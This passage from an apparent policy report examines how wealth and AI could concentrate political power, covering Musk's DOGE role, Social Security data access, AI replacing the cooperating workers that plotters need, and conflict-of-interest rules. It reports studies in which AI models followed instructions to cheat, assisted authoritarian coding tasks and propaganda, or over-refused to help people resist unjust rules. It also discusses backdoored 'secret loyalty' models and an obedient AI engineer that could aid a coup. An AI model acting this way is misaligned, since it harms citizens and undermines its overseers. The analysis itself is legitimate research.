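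If Reuters is right, Musk's order in September 2022 spoiled one attack, but Ukrainian troops still took Beryslav and the city of Kherson that November. He influenced a particular decision, and people may have died because of it, but he did not choose Ukraine's generals or its war aims. His hold over NASA was even weaker. It probably helped protect SpaceX's contracts, but a month after his threat, Congress passed the budget bill he was fighting.

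A threat to withdraw a service also encourages customers to leave. After the Dragon episode, The Washington Post reported that NASA and Pentagon officials had urged SpaceX's competitors to speed up work on alternatives. A supplier would be harder to resist if it ran many services, such as tax collection, payroll and military planning, because the government would take longer to replace it and more of the government's work would be disrupted in the meantime. A small country that bought all of these from a foreign company would be especially vulnerable because it could not build its own or take the owner to court at home.

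A supplier could come closest to controlling a government by giving its models the kind of secret loyalty that could turn a drone against its owner. If officials also relied on those models for advice and intelligence, the supplier could influence many decisions without threatening anyone. Michael had a similar fear about Anthropic. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to do this. The danger would be greater with a supplier whose models the government could not test itself.

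## Elon Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency

Elon Musk spent enormous sums helping Donald Trump win the 2024 election. Trump then gave him a leading role in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a drive to cut federal spending and staff. In the first months of 2025 Musk had people working inside the American government, so he did not need to threaten it from outside, as he later did over SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft. His fortune came mainly from Tesla and SpaceX, not from AI, but no other recent American donor has come so close to running parts of the government.

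### $290 million and a promised job

Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election, according to year-end federal filings (Wright and Leeds-Matthews, *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*). Most of it went to America PAC, his own super PAC, which tried to get first-time and occasional voters to turn out for Trump. Fortune (2024) put the group's spending on Trump's behalf at around $200 million. Musk also gave $20.5 million to a group that assured voters in the last days of the campaign that Trump would not sign a national abortion ban. The Daily Herald called this group "previously mysterious" because Musk's name appeared only in filings published after the election.

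Musk's donations totaled about a tenth of one percent of his fortune. The money surely helped him get the job, but Trump might have chosen him without it. Trump announced in early September 2024 that Musk would lead an efficiency commission, and Musk gave about three-quarters of the money after that month. Timothy Mellon, a banking heir, gave $150 million to another pro-Trump super PAC and received no post, though he may not have wanted one. Vivek Ramaswamy, whom Trump first named as DOGE's co-leader, had given nothing comparable. Trump also had other reasons to want Musk, who owned X and had fired much of its staff without the site collapsing.

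### Who was in charge

Only Congress can create a real department. Trump instead created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025. The order, *Establishing and Implementing the President's “Department of Government Efficiency”* (2025), renamed an existing White House technology office the U.S. DOGE Service and set up a temporary organisation inside it that would end on 4 July 2026. It required every agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four people and to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. It did not empower anyone at DOGE to cancel a contract, dismiss an employee or close an agency. Those powers stayed with the agency heads, most of whom Trump could fire.

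Musk became a special government employee, a temporary position for outsiders who keep their private jobs and work for the government at most 130 days a year. The federal conflict-of-interest law still applied to him. In February a White House official told a court that Musk was a senior adviser to the president, did not work for the DOGE Service and had no formal authority to make decisions. Two weeks later Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE.

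This contradiction mattered because the Constitution requires the president to appoint people with significant government authority as officers, and the Senate must confirm the most senior. In March 2025 a judge in Maryland found that Musk had probably exercised such authority unlawfully when DOGE dismantled USAID, the foreign aid agency. An appeals court suspended the ruling ten days later, reasoning that properly appointed officials had approved the main decisions. As long as an official was willing to approve his decisions, Musk could legally be an adviser and still get much of what he wanted.

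### How DOGE made cuts

The process varied between agencies but typically went like this:

1. An agency took on a DOGE team. Many members came from Musk's companies or other technology firms, and some worked at several agencies at once.
2. The team asked for access to the agency's systems. If a senior civil servant resisted, political appointees could put that person on leave or find someone more willing. David Lebryk, the top career official at the Treasury, left in January 2025 after a dispute over access to its payment systems.
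3. The team looked for things to cut. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, an engineer wrote an AI program to pick out unnecessary contracts. ProPublica found that it had mistaken some worth about $35,000 for contracts worth $34 million.
4. Agency officials cancelled the contracts and grants. An order of 26 February told agency heads to review their contracts and grants together with the DOGE teams.
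5. The government cut staff. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles federal employment, offered about two million workers several months' pay to resign, and some 154,000 accepted. An order of 11 February limited agencies to one new hire for every four people who left. The head of a DOGE team could object to filling a vacancy, but the agency head could overrule the objection.

Some agency heads resisted Musk. In February, OPM emailed federal workers asking what they had done the previous week, and Musk announced that he would treat silence as a resignation. The FBI, the State Department and the Pentagon told their staff not to reply, and OPM soon made replying voluntary. In March, Trump told his cabinet members that they, not Musk, would decide whom to dismiss. In April, Musk helped get his preferred candidate made acting head of the IRS. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent,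 who oversees the IRS, complained to Trump and had the appointee replaced within days.

The president clearly had the power to create a White House office and give orders to agency heads. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let his plan for mass layoffs go ahead because the order behind it was probably lawful (Roll Call, *Supreme Court allows Trump mass layoffs to move forward*, 2025). For other actions, the administration only asserted that it had the power. Congress had established USAID by law and set the amount to be spent on aid, but the administration shut the agency without first asking Congress. A court also found that OPM had wrongly fired 25,000 recently hired workers at other agencies. The government was still appealing in August 2026, according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*.

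### Social Security's records

The Social Security Administration pays pensions and disability benefits to nearly 72 million people and holds bank details, tax information and medical histories. Musk had claimed that huge numbers of dead people were drawing benefits. According to the Fourth Circuit's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), DOGE's staff sought "unprecedented" access to the agency's systems, career officials resigned in the standoff that followed, and a new acting chief, Leland Dudek, let the team in. Dudek later said in interviews for Hager's *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (2025) that the team's members did not know what they were doing.

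Two unions and a retirees' group sued in February 2025. The Privacy Act lets an agency show personal records to its own employees only if they need them for their work. The government argued that the team needed the records to find fraud and modernise the agency's technology. But a fraud review at the agency normally starts with anonymised data, and reviewers open individual files only when an entry looks suspicious.

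Judge Ellen Hollander agreed that looking for fraud was in the public interest but objected to DOGE's methods, according to OPB's *Judge blocks DOGE access to sensitive Social Security data* (2025). Her order of 17 April 2025 let the team see anonymised data, and also individual people's files if it explained in writing why it needed them.

On 6 June, the Supreme Court suspended her order in *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025). This let the team use the records before any court had finally decided whether doing so was legal. The majority barely explained its decision, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that the government had not shown how waiting would harm it. On the same day, the court paused orders in another case that would have made DOGE disclose internal information (Howe, 2025, *Supreme Court sides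 with Trump in two DOGE suits*).

In January 2026 the government corrected what it had told Judge Hollander. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs, sent the appeals court a copy of the correction, which contained these admissions:

- A team member had searched personal records on the morning of 24 March 2025, four days after Hollander first ordered the agency to cut off access.
- On 3 March a team member had copied Steve Davis, a longtime aide of Musk's who was then at DOGE, into an email with an encrypted file. The agency believes the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but it cannot open the file and does not know whether Davis could.
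- For ten days in March the team had shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service the agency had not approved for this. The agency cannot tell what data they were.
- A team member had signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. The agency had found no evidence that the group received its data. It referred two cases to the office that enforces limits on federal employees' political activity.

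Vladeck, a law professor, counted six material misrepresentations in the government's earlier statements. The government maintained that officials had believed those statements when they made them.

Whistleblowers made more serious allegations. In 2025 the Social Security Administration's chief data officer alleged that DOGE staff had put a copy of the Numident, the agency's database of everyone who has been given a Social Security number, on a cloud server that lacked the monitoring its security rules required. The January filing does not confirm this, though American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* (2026) says it seems to. The filing did not mention anyone copying the Numident to a cloud server, and the agency could not tell what data the team had shared through Cloudflare. A second whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer had told colleagues he had the database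 on a thumb drive for use at his new employer, and that he expected a pardon if this was illegal. That would be by far the most serious breach, but the allegation rests on what colleagues say he told them. A third complaint, from June 2026, alleged a plan to add 2.7 million people to the agency's list of the dead to trigger immigration enforcement (Bracken, 2026, *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’*).

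In April 2026 the appeals court ruled that the plaintiffs could probably sue. Most of its judges compared them to a patient whose psychiatrist hands a private journal to the office janitor. But the court cancelled Hollander's order because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. Law & Crime's *'Discovery is appropriate'* reported that the court called the government's new admissions "alarming" but did not count them because it was judging the evidence from 2025.

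Hollander then let the plaintiffs demand documents and testimony. In the Social Security Administration's *Defendants’ Motion to Rescind or Stay Court’s April 14 Order* (2026), the government argued that nothing remained to decide because every member of the team had left. She rejected the motion in June.

### Auditors without the records

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, could establish only part of what DOGE did elsewhere. It reported in April 2026 that the Treasury had given its DOGE team broad access to three payment systems without fully applying its security controls, and that one team member had not properly protected information. At the National Labor Relations Board, a whistleblower alleged that DOGE staff took data in March 2025. GAO found no evidence that DOGE staff had entered the board's systems between mid-April and late July 2025,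 but its review did not cover March.

GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published that September, covered six more agencies. Four reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems in total, but did not give GAO enough information to determine how much the teams could see or change. The other two would not identify any systems. Two agencies disputed GAO's right to investigate (DiMolfetta, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, 2026). In October a judge ruled that OPM had unlawfully given DOGE access to federal employees' personal data (Federal News Network, *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules*, 2026).

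The broad access and poor safeguards are well documented. The evidence that anyone stole or misused data on a large scale is much weaker, partly because agencies kept incomplete records or withheld them.

### What the cuts saved

| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Cuts Musk promised in October 2024 | at least $2 trillion |
| Savings DOGE claimed by October 2025 | $214 billion |
| Spending Congress cancelled in July 2025 | $9 billion |
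| Change in federal spending, fiscal 2024 to 2025 | up nearly $300 billion |

Nobody has produced a reliable total for DOGE's savings. The claimed figure was too high partly because DOGE often used a contract's ceiling, the most an agency could spend under it. If an agency has spent $25 million on a contract with a $100 million ceiling and expects to spend another $5 million, cancelling it saves $5 million, but counting from the ceiling gives $75 million. Politico examined $32.7 billion of claimed contract savings in August 2025 and could verify about $1.4 billion. The New York Times later found that the 13 largest items on DOGE's list of cancelled contracts and grants were all wrong.

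DOGE also concentrated on a small part of the budget. The federal workforce shrank by about 9% in 2025, but civilian pay and benefits are only about 5% of federal spending. Spending on pensions, health care and interest on the debt kept growing. Total spending rose, though it might have risen further without the cuts.

DOGE had a much larger effect on some agencies than on the budget. The administration cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes and moved what remained to the State Department in July 2025. Congress later cancelled some of the money for foreign aid, but by then little of the agency was left. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Musk had publicly declared dead, survived with a much smaller workload.

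### Musk's companies

Musk had a lot to gain from friendlier regulators. When Trump took office, Musk and his companies faced 65 actual or potential actions by 11 federal agencies, according to Democratic staff on a Senate committee, who estimated the possible liability at up to $2.37 billion. That is about eight times what he spent on the election, but the estimate does not measure how much liability officials forgave.

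The clearest documented benefit to Musk came in February 2025, when the Justice Department dropped a case accusing SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees and asylum seekers. There is no public evidence that Musk asked for this, and the new administration had little sympathy for such cases. Other agencies still acted against him and his companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission continued its lawsuit against him for disclosing his Twitter stake late, and in October 2025 the road safety regulator opened a new investigation into Tesla's driving software.

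DOGE's entry into the consumer bureau is more troubling, because X was then planning a payment service that the bureau might have supervised. Musk had a serious conflict of interest, whatever his motives, and DOGE staff had a chance to see competitors' confidential information. It is unknown whether anyone used such information for his companies.

Working for Trump also cost Musk money. Protesters picketed Tesla showrooms, and the company delivered 13% fewer cars in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, though it was also switching production to a new version of its best-selling model. The budget law Trump signed in July ended the tax credit for buyers of electric cars.

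### After Musk left

Musk announced his departure on 28 May 2025, as his 130 days were running out. He and Trump fell out publicly the following week over the budget bill, which Musk called a "disgusting abomination". Musk also said Trump would have lost the election without him. He announced a new political party but never built it. By the end of the year he and Trump were on better terms. Musk's super PAC supported Republicans in 2026, but he did not get his old role back.

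In November 2025 OPM's director told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central organisation. The temporary body expired on schedule in July 2026, though GAO noted that the wider DOGE Service and staff in the agencies could continue. Hager had reported in September 2025 that several members of DOGE's Social Security team had taken permanent jobs at the agency, including the top technology posts. The government said they had all left by April 2026.

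The administration kept using personal data after Musk left. In June 2026 a judge ordered DOGE and several agencies to stop pooling citizens' data for a Homeland Security system that checks citizenship, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Voter Info Centralization Blocked as Privacy Breach* (2026). The administration had been expanding the system to carry out Trump's order on elections. Trump could end Musk's appointment in a day, but no one could be sure of recovering copied data. In the OPM case, the plaintiffs were still asking in October for the deletion of any copies that DOGE staff had kept.

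### Capture, delegation or reform?

Supporters saw DOGE as an ordinary effort to reduce waste, done faster than usual. Earlier presidents had tried similar things. Ronald Reagan asked the businessman J. Peter Grace to find waste in the 1980s, and Grace's commission claimed it could save $424 billion over three years, which government auditors thought much too high. But Grace's executives wrote recommendations and did not run agencies' computer systems. Bill Clinton's administration cut several hundred thousand federal jobs in the 1990s, after Congress passed a law to pay for voluntary departures. DOGE's aims were fairly ordinary, but a donor with major federal contracts had never had such a large part in carrying them out.

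Critics saw a private takeover of the state, which fits what happened at USAID and OPM, where people loyal to Musk seem to have made many of the decisions for a few weeks. On the scale used for the other cases, Musk came close to capturing several agencies. He did not control the state, because cabinet members could overrule him when Trump backed them, and he could not stop a bill he hated and that hurt his own company.

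The best explanation is that Trump used a rich ally to do what he already wanted. Trump had campaigned on shrinking the bureaucracy, and his layoffs continued after Musk left. Musk brought staff, speed and a willingness to take the blame. He gained more operational power than campaign spending normally buys, but he depended on Trump to keep it, as the Guptas had depended on Jacob Zuma. When Musk and Trump fell out, many of the people Musk had brought into government stayed in their jobs, and none of them is known to have disobeyed Trump for Musk's sake.

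## Does AI replace the people whose cooperation wealth needs?

In most cases so far, rich men had to rely on people who could refuse them, such as the career officials who resisted DOGE at Social Security. Several researchers argue that AI could remove this limit by doing such people's work. Their argument is much stronger for people needed for their labour than for people needed for their legal authority to vote, sign an order or decide a case.

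### Buying work without workers

The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can rule alone. A ruler needs people to collect taxes, run offices, shape what the public hears, and fight.
2. Those people can refuse, leak, change sides or raise their price. Mcebisi Jonas turned down the Guptas' alleged bribe, someone leaked the family's emails, Francesco Sforza turned his army on Milan, and Peru's television owners held out for huge bribes.
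3. AI becomes able to do their work.
4. Anyone with enough money can then buy the work without running those risks.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003) builds a theory of politics on them. Its term "winning coalition" means the people whose support a ruler must keep. A ruler with a small coalition can keep it loyal with private favours, while one who needs millions of supporters must provide things that benefit nearly everyone, such as roads and safe streets. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on loyalty. Split among 1,000 supporters, that is $1 million each. If AI let him manage with ten, he could pay each of them $10 million and keep $900 million.

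Forethought points out that even dictators rely on others today, which spreads power through society. AI workers loyal to one person could end that reliance. After a coup, the new ruler could use them to withstand a general strike, and could later replace even the allies who had helped him. This assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts and can control robots, which was far beyond what existed when Forethought's report appeared in 2025.

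Rose Hadshar, one of the report's three authors, applied the idea to wealth in an 80,000 Hours podcast. A billionaire who wants more work done soon runs into limits, because people have particular skills and won't do certain jobs, organisations become inefficient above a certain size, and new humans take a long time to grow up. With AI, he could pay for more computing power and run more copies of the AI. That would speed up the loop in which wealth and power build each other.

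Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that whole classes of people could lose their bargaining power in the same way. A feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and the peasants who grew his food. European elites later gave up some wealth and power to workers, partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. The owner of enough robots would have much less to fear from riots or strikes. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case.

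A state could come to need its citizens less without anyone planning it. A government might automate its tax office to save money and its army to keep up with a rival, and each decision might be sensible. But the state would then depend less on citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and could ignore them more safely. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Elections might well continue, but Hadshar imagines parties choosing their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies, so that voters pick among people the companies already approve of.

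### Three hundred people and ten

A scheme is less likely to be exposed if it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 300, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If AI does the work of 290 of them, the chance that at least one of the other ten exposes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

People don't act independently, though. Plotters recruit for loyalty, and some do it better than others. Suppose that in half of all schemes each person has only a 0.1% chance of talking, and in the other half each has a 1.9% chance. The average is still 1%, but 300 people would expose a scheme only 63% of the time, and ten people about 9%. Replacing most of the 300 with AI still helps the plotters a great deal, but less than the first calculation suggested.

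People also watch what others do. Hadshar notes that a single battalion has sometimes taken over a country because the rest of the army believed the battalion had already won. During Prigozhin's mutiny, by contrast, each unit that stayed out may have given the others a reason to stay out too.

The ten people who remain may also be more dangerous to the plotters. A clerk in a scheme of 300 might see one odd invoice, but someone who supervises the AI systems could copy all their instructions and logs. If each of the ten had a 10% chance of exposing the scheme, the total risk of exposure would be back up to 65%.

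### Would a machine refuse?

The fourth step assumes that AI will do what a person might not. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with small sums of money in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). They asked 390 people to write instructions telling someone else how to report the results of ten die rolls, with higher numbers earning more, up to six cents a roll. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 other people, who earned a bonus for following them, and to four AI models. They also ran a version in which participants reported their earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross.

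Human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the models complied with about 60% to 95%. Many people gave up money to stay honest. A general reminder about fairness did not make the models reliably honest. A blunt ban on misreporting that specific task, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best, but a user who wants the model to obey such instructions is unlikely to add one.

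Köbis and colleagues also found that people cheated more when they could leave the details to a machine. About 95% were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, but only about 15% were honest when they could set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A rich person's managers might likewise find it easier to ask an AI agent to get a permit approved than to tell a colleague to bribe someone.

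The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, and lying about a die is very different from helping to overthrow a government. *The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, is a closer test. In March 2026, Hall gave five leading models 138 authoritarian scenarios. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted many direct requests, while Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused far fewer. In the hardest version, Hall asked for ordinary-looking changes to code, and the surrounding files made it fairly obvious that the code served an authoritarian project. All five models mostly complied. A human programmer who opened the same files might have noticed and told someone.

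Newer models may refuse more. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post about a later run with 20 models, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. Llama was also poor at programming, so a plotter who switched to it to avoid refusals would have gotten worse work.

A plotter would easily find AI help with propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested whether 17 models would assist with influence campaigns, using examples from more than 2,100 real operations linked to authoritarian states. Most helped at least some of the time, and some invented details that made the original claims more harmful.

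As *PowerBench* (2026) notes, Anthropic's policies forbid helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's forbid helping to erode civic participation. These rules constrain customers much more than they do the companies' owners. An owner who controls the training can produce a version of the model that refuses nothing, and anyone with the skill can download an open model for free and retrain it the same way.

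AI models' refusals can also help a usurper. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models refuse to help people get around rules even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. Once a usurper controlled the government, such models might refuse to help people resist him.

### Canvassers and letter writers

In 2026 AI could do one part of a canvasser's job, persuasion, very well. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had Americans talk with a chatbot before the 2024 election. When it argued for Kamala Harris, it moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. But these people had agreed to take part in a study. A campaign must first get busy voters to listen, which is harder, and in the United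 States it needs their consent before it calls their mobile phones with an AI voice.

AI has gone further in replacing the citizens who write to officials. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments the government received. People he asked to distinguish them from genuine comments did no better than chance. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner later sent about 32,000 letters to some 7,000 state legislators, some written by an early language model and the rest by students. The legislators' reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI's letters than for the students'.

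Those were experiments, but lobbyists have since used the technique. In 2025, air-quality regulators in Southern California received more than 20,000 comments opposing limits on gas heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that the comments came through an AI-powered campaigning platform, and that several of the supposed senders told the agency they had not written them. The board rejected the limits by seven votes to five. The gas industry had also lobbied hard against them, so the comments may not have changed the result.

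Fake letters to officials predate language models. New York's attorney general found that broadband companies had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments on internet regulation in 2017, or about 50 cents each. AI makes fake comments even cheaper and lets each one read differently. Once officials know this, they have good reason to discount letters and give more weight to people who turn up in person. Federal agencies also don't have to count comments like votes, but they do have to answer serious arguments, and a company with AI could supply enough of those to slow a rule down.

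### Lobbyists, reporters and officials

A lobbyist's job combines knowledge with personal contacts. AI can already read a long bill overnight, find the clause that hurts a client and draft an amendment. But it lacks the personal connection of a lobbyist who spent six years working for the senator who must accept the amendment. When lobbyists lost such a contact, their revenue fell by about a quarter, as we saw earlier. AI could do some of the work that brings in the other three-quarters, which would make lobbying cheaper for everyone and make contacts a larger share of what clients pay for.

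AI writers are useful to a media owner because they don't resign in protest or call a story's cancellation political, as one of the *60 Minutes* correspondents did. A model could give an owner compliant summaries of the day's news, but a person still has to persuade a frightened official to hand over a document. Vladimiro Montesinos was also paying Peru's television stations for their silence, and an owner's AI doesn't silence his competitors.

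Officials are harder to replace, because many government decisions need a named person with the legal power to make them. DOGE used an AI program to pick out contracts to cancel, but agency officials still had to cancel them. However, AI could make it harder for the staff under these officials to resist. Career staff can obstruct a bad order partly because nobody else knows how the systems work. If AI could run a payment system, an agency head would need far fewer willing experts to misuse it.

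Soldiers were the furthest from being replaced in 2026, as Russia's losses in Mali suggest.

### When AI companies pay for the government

Governments need people's money as well as their work. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that states build schools and fair courts largely because educated, productive citizens pay more tax and can remove rulers who neglect them. If AI does most of the work, the government will get most of its money from a few companies and have less reason to invest in everyone else.

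Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and worse governments. Taxes on companies of all kinds brought in only 11.5% of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022. Resource states rely far more heavily on a single source, though the figures below are rough, especially the one for Equatorial Guinea, which Hadshar gave from memory:

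| Country | Share of public revenue from oil or mining | Government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | 30% | Stable democracy |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 33% | Long history of conflict and authoritarian rule |
| Saudi Arabia | 75% | Monarchy |
| Equatorial Guinea | 90% | Dictatorship |

Norway is the obvious counterexample. The usual explanation is that it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Hadshar raises the possibility that it escaped because oil supplies less than a third of its revenue. If she is right, strong institutions might not protect a country that got nearly all its revenue from AI.

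The evidence slightly favours the usual explanation. Congo relies on mining about as heavily as Norway relies on oil, so the share of revenue can't be the full explanation. Timor-Leste has drawn most of its public revenue from oil and gas for much of the time since independence in 2002, yet its governments have changed through elections. But it is a small, young state. No large, rich democracy has ever depended on one industry as heavily as Equatorial Guinea does, so we don't know how one would cope.

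Even autocracies with similar resources differ greatly in how their people fare. The Intelligence Curse quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The quoted researchers think some rulers spend on welfare because they fear revolt. The Intelligence Curse argues that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear as well.

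The resource curse itself is disputed. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* describes two decades of research linking oil to autocracy, civil conflict and slow growth. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over two centuries and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Autocracies may depend on oil because they failed to develop other industries.

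In most oil states the government owns the oil, so oil money strengthens the ruler, but AI companies belong to private shareholders. Carvalho expects that if AI put many people out of work, income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed benefits, and the government would have to make a deal with the AI companies over taxes. The companies could then demand a say in government spending, which would give them leverage over the whole budget, much as SpaceX had over one service in Ukraine. That was a distant prospect in late 2026. Anthropic was making an operating loss, and unprofitable companies pay little tax on profits.

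### Rivals, engineers and judges

If everyone has AI, much of the advantage it gives any one of them may cancel out. The two rival networks of AI donors, for instance, could use the same chatbots to write their advertisements. Carvalho thinks the danger would shrink considerably if advanced AI became cheap to develop and run, because small organisations and poor countries could then have their own. Hadshar replies that rich people could still afford far more computing power and so run far more copies of an AI. She also expects the leading developers to be well ahead of everyone else. A lead would matter most if it were large and one person controlled it.

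AI also creates new intermediaries. Someone who replaces 1,000 clerks with AI now depends on the company that supplies the model, the owner of the data centre and the engineers who keep it running. The theory of winning coalitions suggests that these people could be harder to control than the clerks were. A supporter tempted to join a rival has to consider whether the rival will keep him. If 1,000 supporters are drawn from 100,000 people who would do equally well, each has about a 1% chance of a place under the rival, so he stays loyal. If the ruler needs ten of the only twelve engineers who understand the system, each engineer has about an 83% chance of being wanted by the rival too, so he can demand more in return for his loyalty.

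The head of an AI company is in a better position than other rich people because he already employs the engineers. Forethought warns that he could eventually replace them too. In one of its scenarios, a company trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction. Some human engineers want it to obey ethical limits as well, but managers reject this because they think it would slow the work. The AI engineer will carry out orders that a worried employee might have refused, including some that could later help with a coup.

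The law also reserves some decisions for particular people. A bill needs a majority in the House, where only members can vote, however much AI its supporters own. A court ruling needs a judge. A rich person could use AI to find out what each legislator wants or fears, but he would still have to win over enough of them, unless he was willing to break the law openly.

Seizing power openly would alert everyone who might resist, but the warning helps only if they can still act. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly, and a special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag legislators from the chamber. Within hours 190 legislators voted to end martial law, and Yoon backed down. If machines trained to obey the president had surrounded the building, the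 vote might not have happened.

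## Rules on conflicts of interest, ownership and procurement

People still have to sign orders, approve mergers and award contracts, and most proposed safeguards are rules about how they do so. Some limit what officials may own, some limit who may buy a television network, and some set the terms on which a ministry buys AI. Governments have tried many of these rules, which have worked best when their enforcers did not answer to the person they were restraining.

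### An official with shares to protect

Suppose an AI founder takes a government post while holding $20 billion of shares in one company. There are four usual ways to deal with the conflict:

| Rule | What the founder must do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Publish a list of investments | Voters know about the shares, but the founder can still make decisions that raise their price |
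| Recusal | Stay out of decisions that affect the shares | The founder cannot work on AI policy, and perhaps not on chips or electricity either |
| Blind trust | Hand the shares to an independent manager | The founder still knows what the trust holds until the manager sells the shares |
| Forced sale | Sell before taking office | The conflict ends, but a large sale takes time and can bring a huge tax bill |

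American law relies mainly on recusal. The criminal statute, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), bars executive branch employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a matter that affects their own finances or those of their spouse, business partners or outside employer. Giving advice counts as taking part, and the ban covers special government employees such as Elon Musk. But under the Office of Government Ethics's *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), the ban applies only to a "particular matter" with a direct and predictable effect on the employee's finances. A general drive to cut spending would usually not qualify. The president and vice-president are exempt, so a president who owned television channels, as Silvio Berlusconi did in Italy, could keep them.

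The official who makes an appointment can also waive the ban in advance. In March 2025 the White House counsel gave David Sacks a waiver covering "any conflict of interest" in general matters concerning digital assets. The Lever pointed out that Trump had fired the head of the ethics office a month earlier. Kathleen Clark, a law professor, told NPR that Sacks's waivers were "like a presidential pardon in advance". Sacks replied that the ethics office had approved them and that he had sold investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars at substantial cost to himself. That may well be true. American law lets most officials postpone capital gains tax when they sell to avoid a conflict, but not special government employees, so these temporary advisers have less reason to sell.

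Musk seems to have judged his own conflicts of interest. The White House said he would excuse himself if one arose (Pringle, 2025, *The person ruling on Elon Musk’s DOGE conflicts of interest is…Elon Musk*). Senator Adam Schiff complained that Congress did not know whether Musk had a waiver, without which some of his work might have been a crime (Schiff, 2025). The Justice Department, whose leaders Trump had appointed, would have decided whether to prosecute.

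A rule that required officials to sell conflicting business interests, with no waivers, would probably have kept Musk out of DOGE, because he was unlikely to sell SpaceX for a 130-day job. The rule would not have stopped him from phoning the president daily as a private citizen.

### A law that Berlusconi's majority passed

Italy's parliament passed a conflict-of-interest law in 2004, while Berlusconi was prime minister. It barred ministers from running companies but not from owning them, so he could keep Mediaset as long as other people managed it.

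The competition authority enforces the law and reports to parliament on how it works. According to AGCM's *Relazione semestrale sul conflitto di interessi* (2006), ministers gave up every forbidden outside job the authority found, and it had to open a formal investigation in only three cases. It had much less success with ownership, where it had to show both that a decision gave a minister's assets a special advantage and that it harmed the public interest. The authority thought the second condition made the law hard to apply even when a measure clearly favoured a minister. It dropped most complaints at an early stage.

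One complaint concerned a junior health minister whose spouse and daughter owned a medical publisher. Drug and food companies affected by the ministry's work bought the publisher's publications. The authority closed the matter because it saw no direct causal link between the minister's duties and the sales. A test requiring such a link would hardly have caught the advertising that regulated companies moved to Mediaset while Berlusconi governed.

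The authority's president, Antonio Catricalà, told parliament that even a proven breach often had no consequence beyond political embarrassment (Catricalà 2006). The law is still in force, and the authority sent parliament its 41st report on it in December 2025.

The best test of Italy's conflict-of-interest law was a subsidy for digital television decoders. A bill in the Senato della Repubblica's *Nuove norme in materia di risoluzione dei conflitti di interessi* (2006) put the subsidy's cost at over €200 million and cited it as proof that the law did not work. Berlusconi's brother controlled a company that sold decoders, and the competition authority opened an investigation, according to Italy Magazine's *Antitrust probes Berlusconi over decoder* (2005). But it was the European Commission that acted against the broadcasters' gains, ruling in 2007 that the 2004 and 2005 subsidies were illegal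 state aid to broadcasters, including Mediaset, and ordering Italy to recover the money.

### Why a trust did not solve Babiš's problem

Andrej Babiš has now put his company Agrofert into trusts twice. The first time, a 2017 Czech law made him move it into two trusts, according to VSquare, but the European Commission's auditors later concluded that he still controlled it. By October 2025 he was the sole owner again and about to return as prime minister. DW reported that Czech law did not recognise blind trusts.

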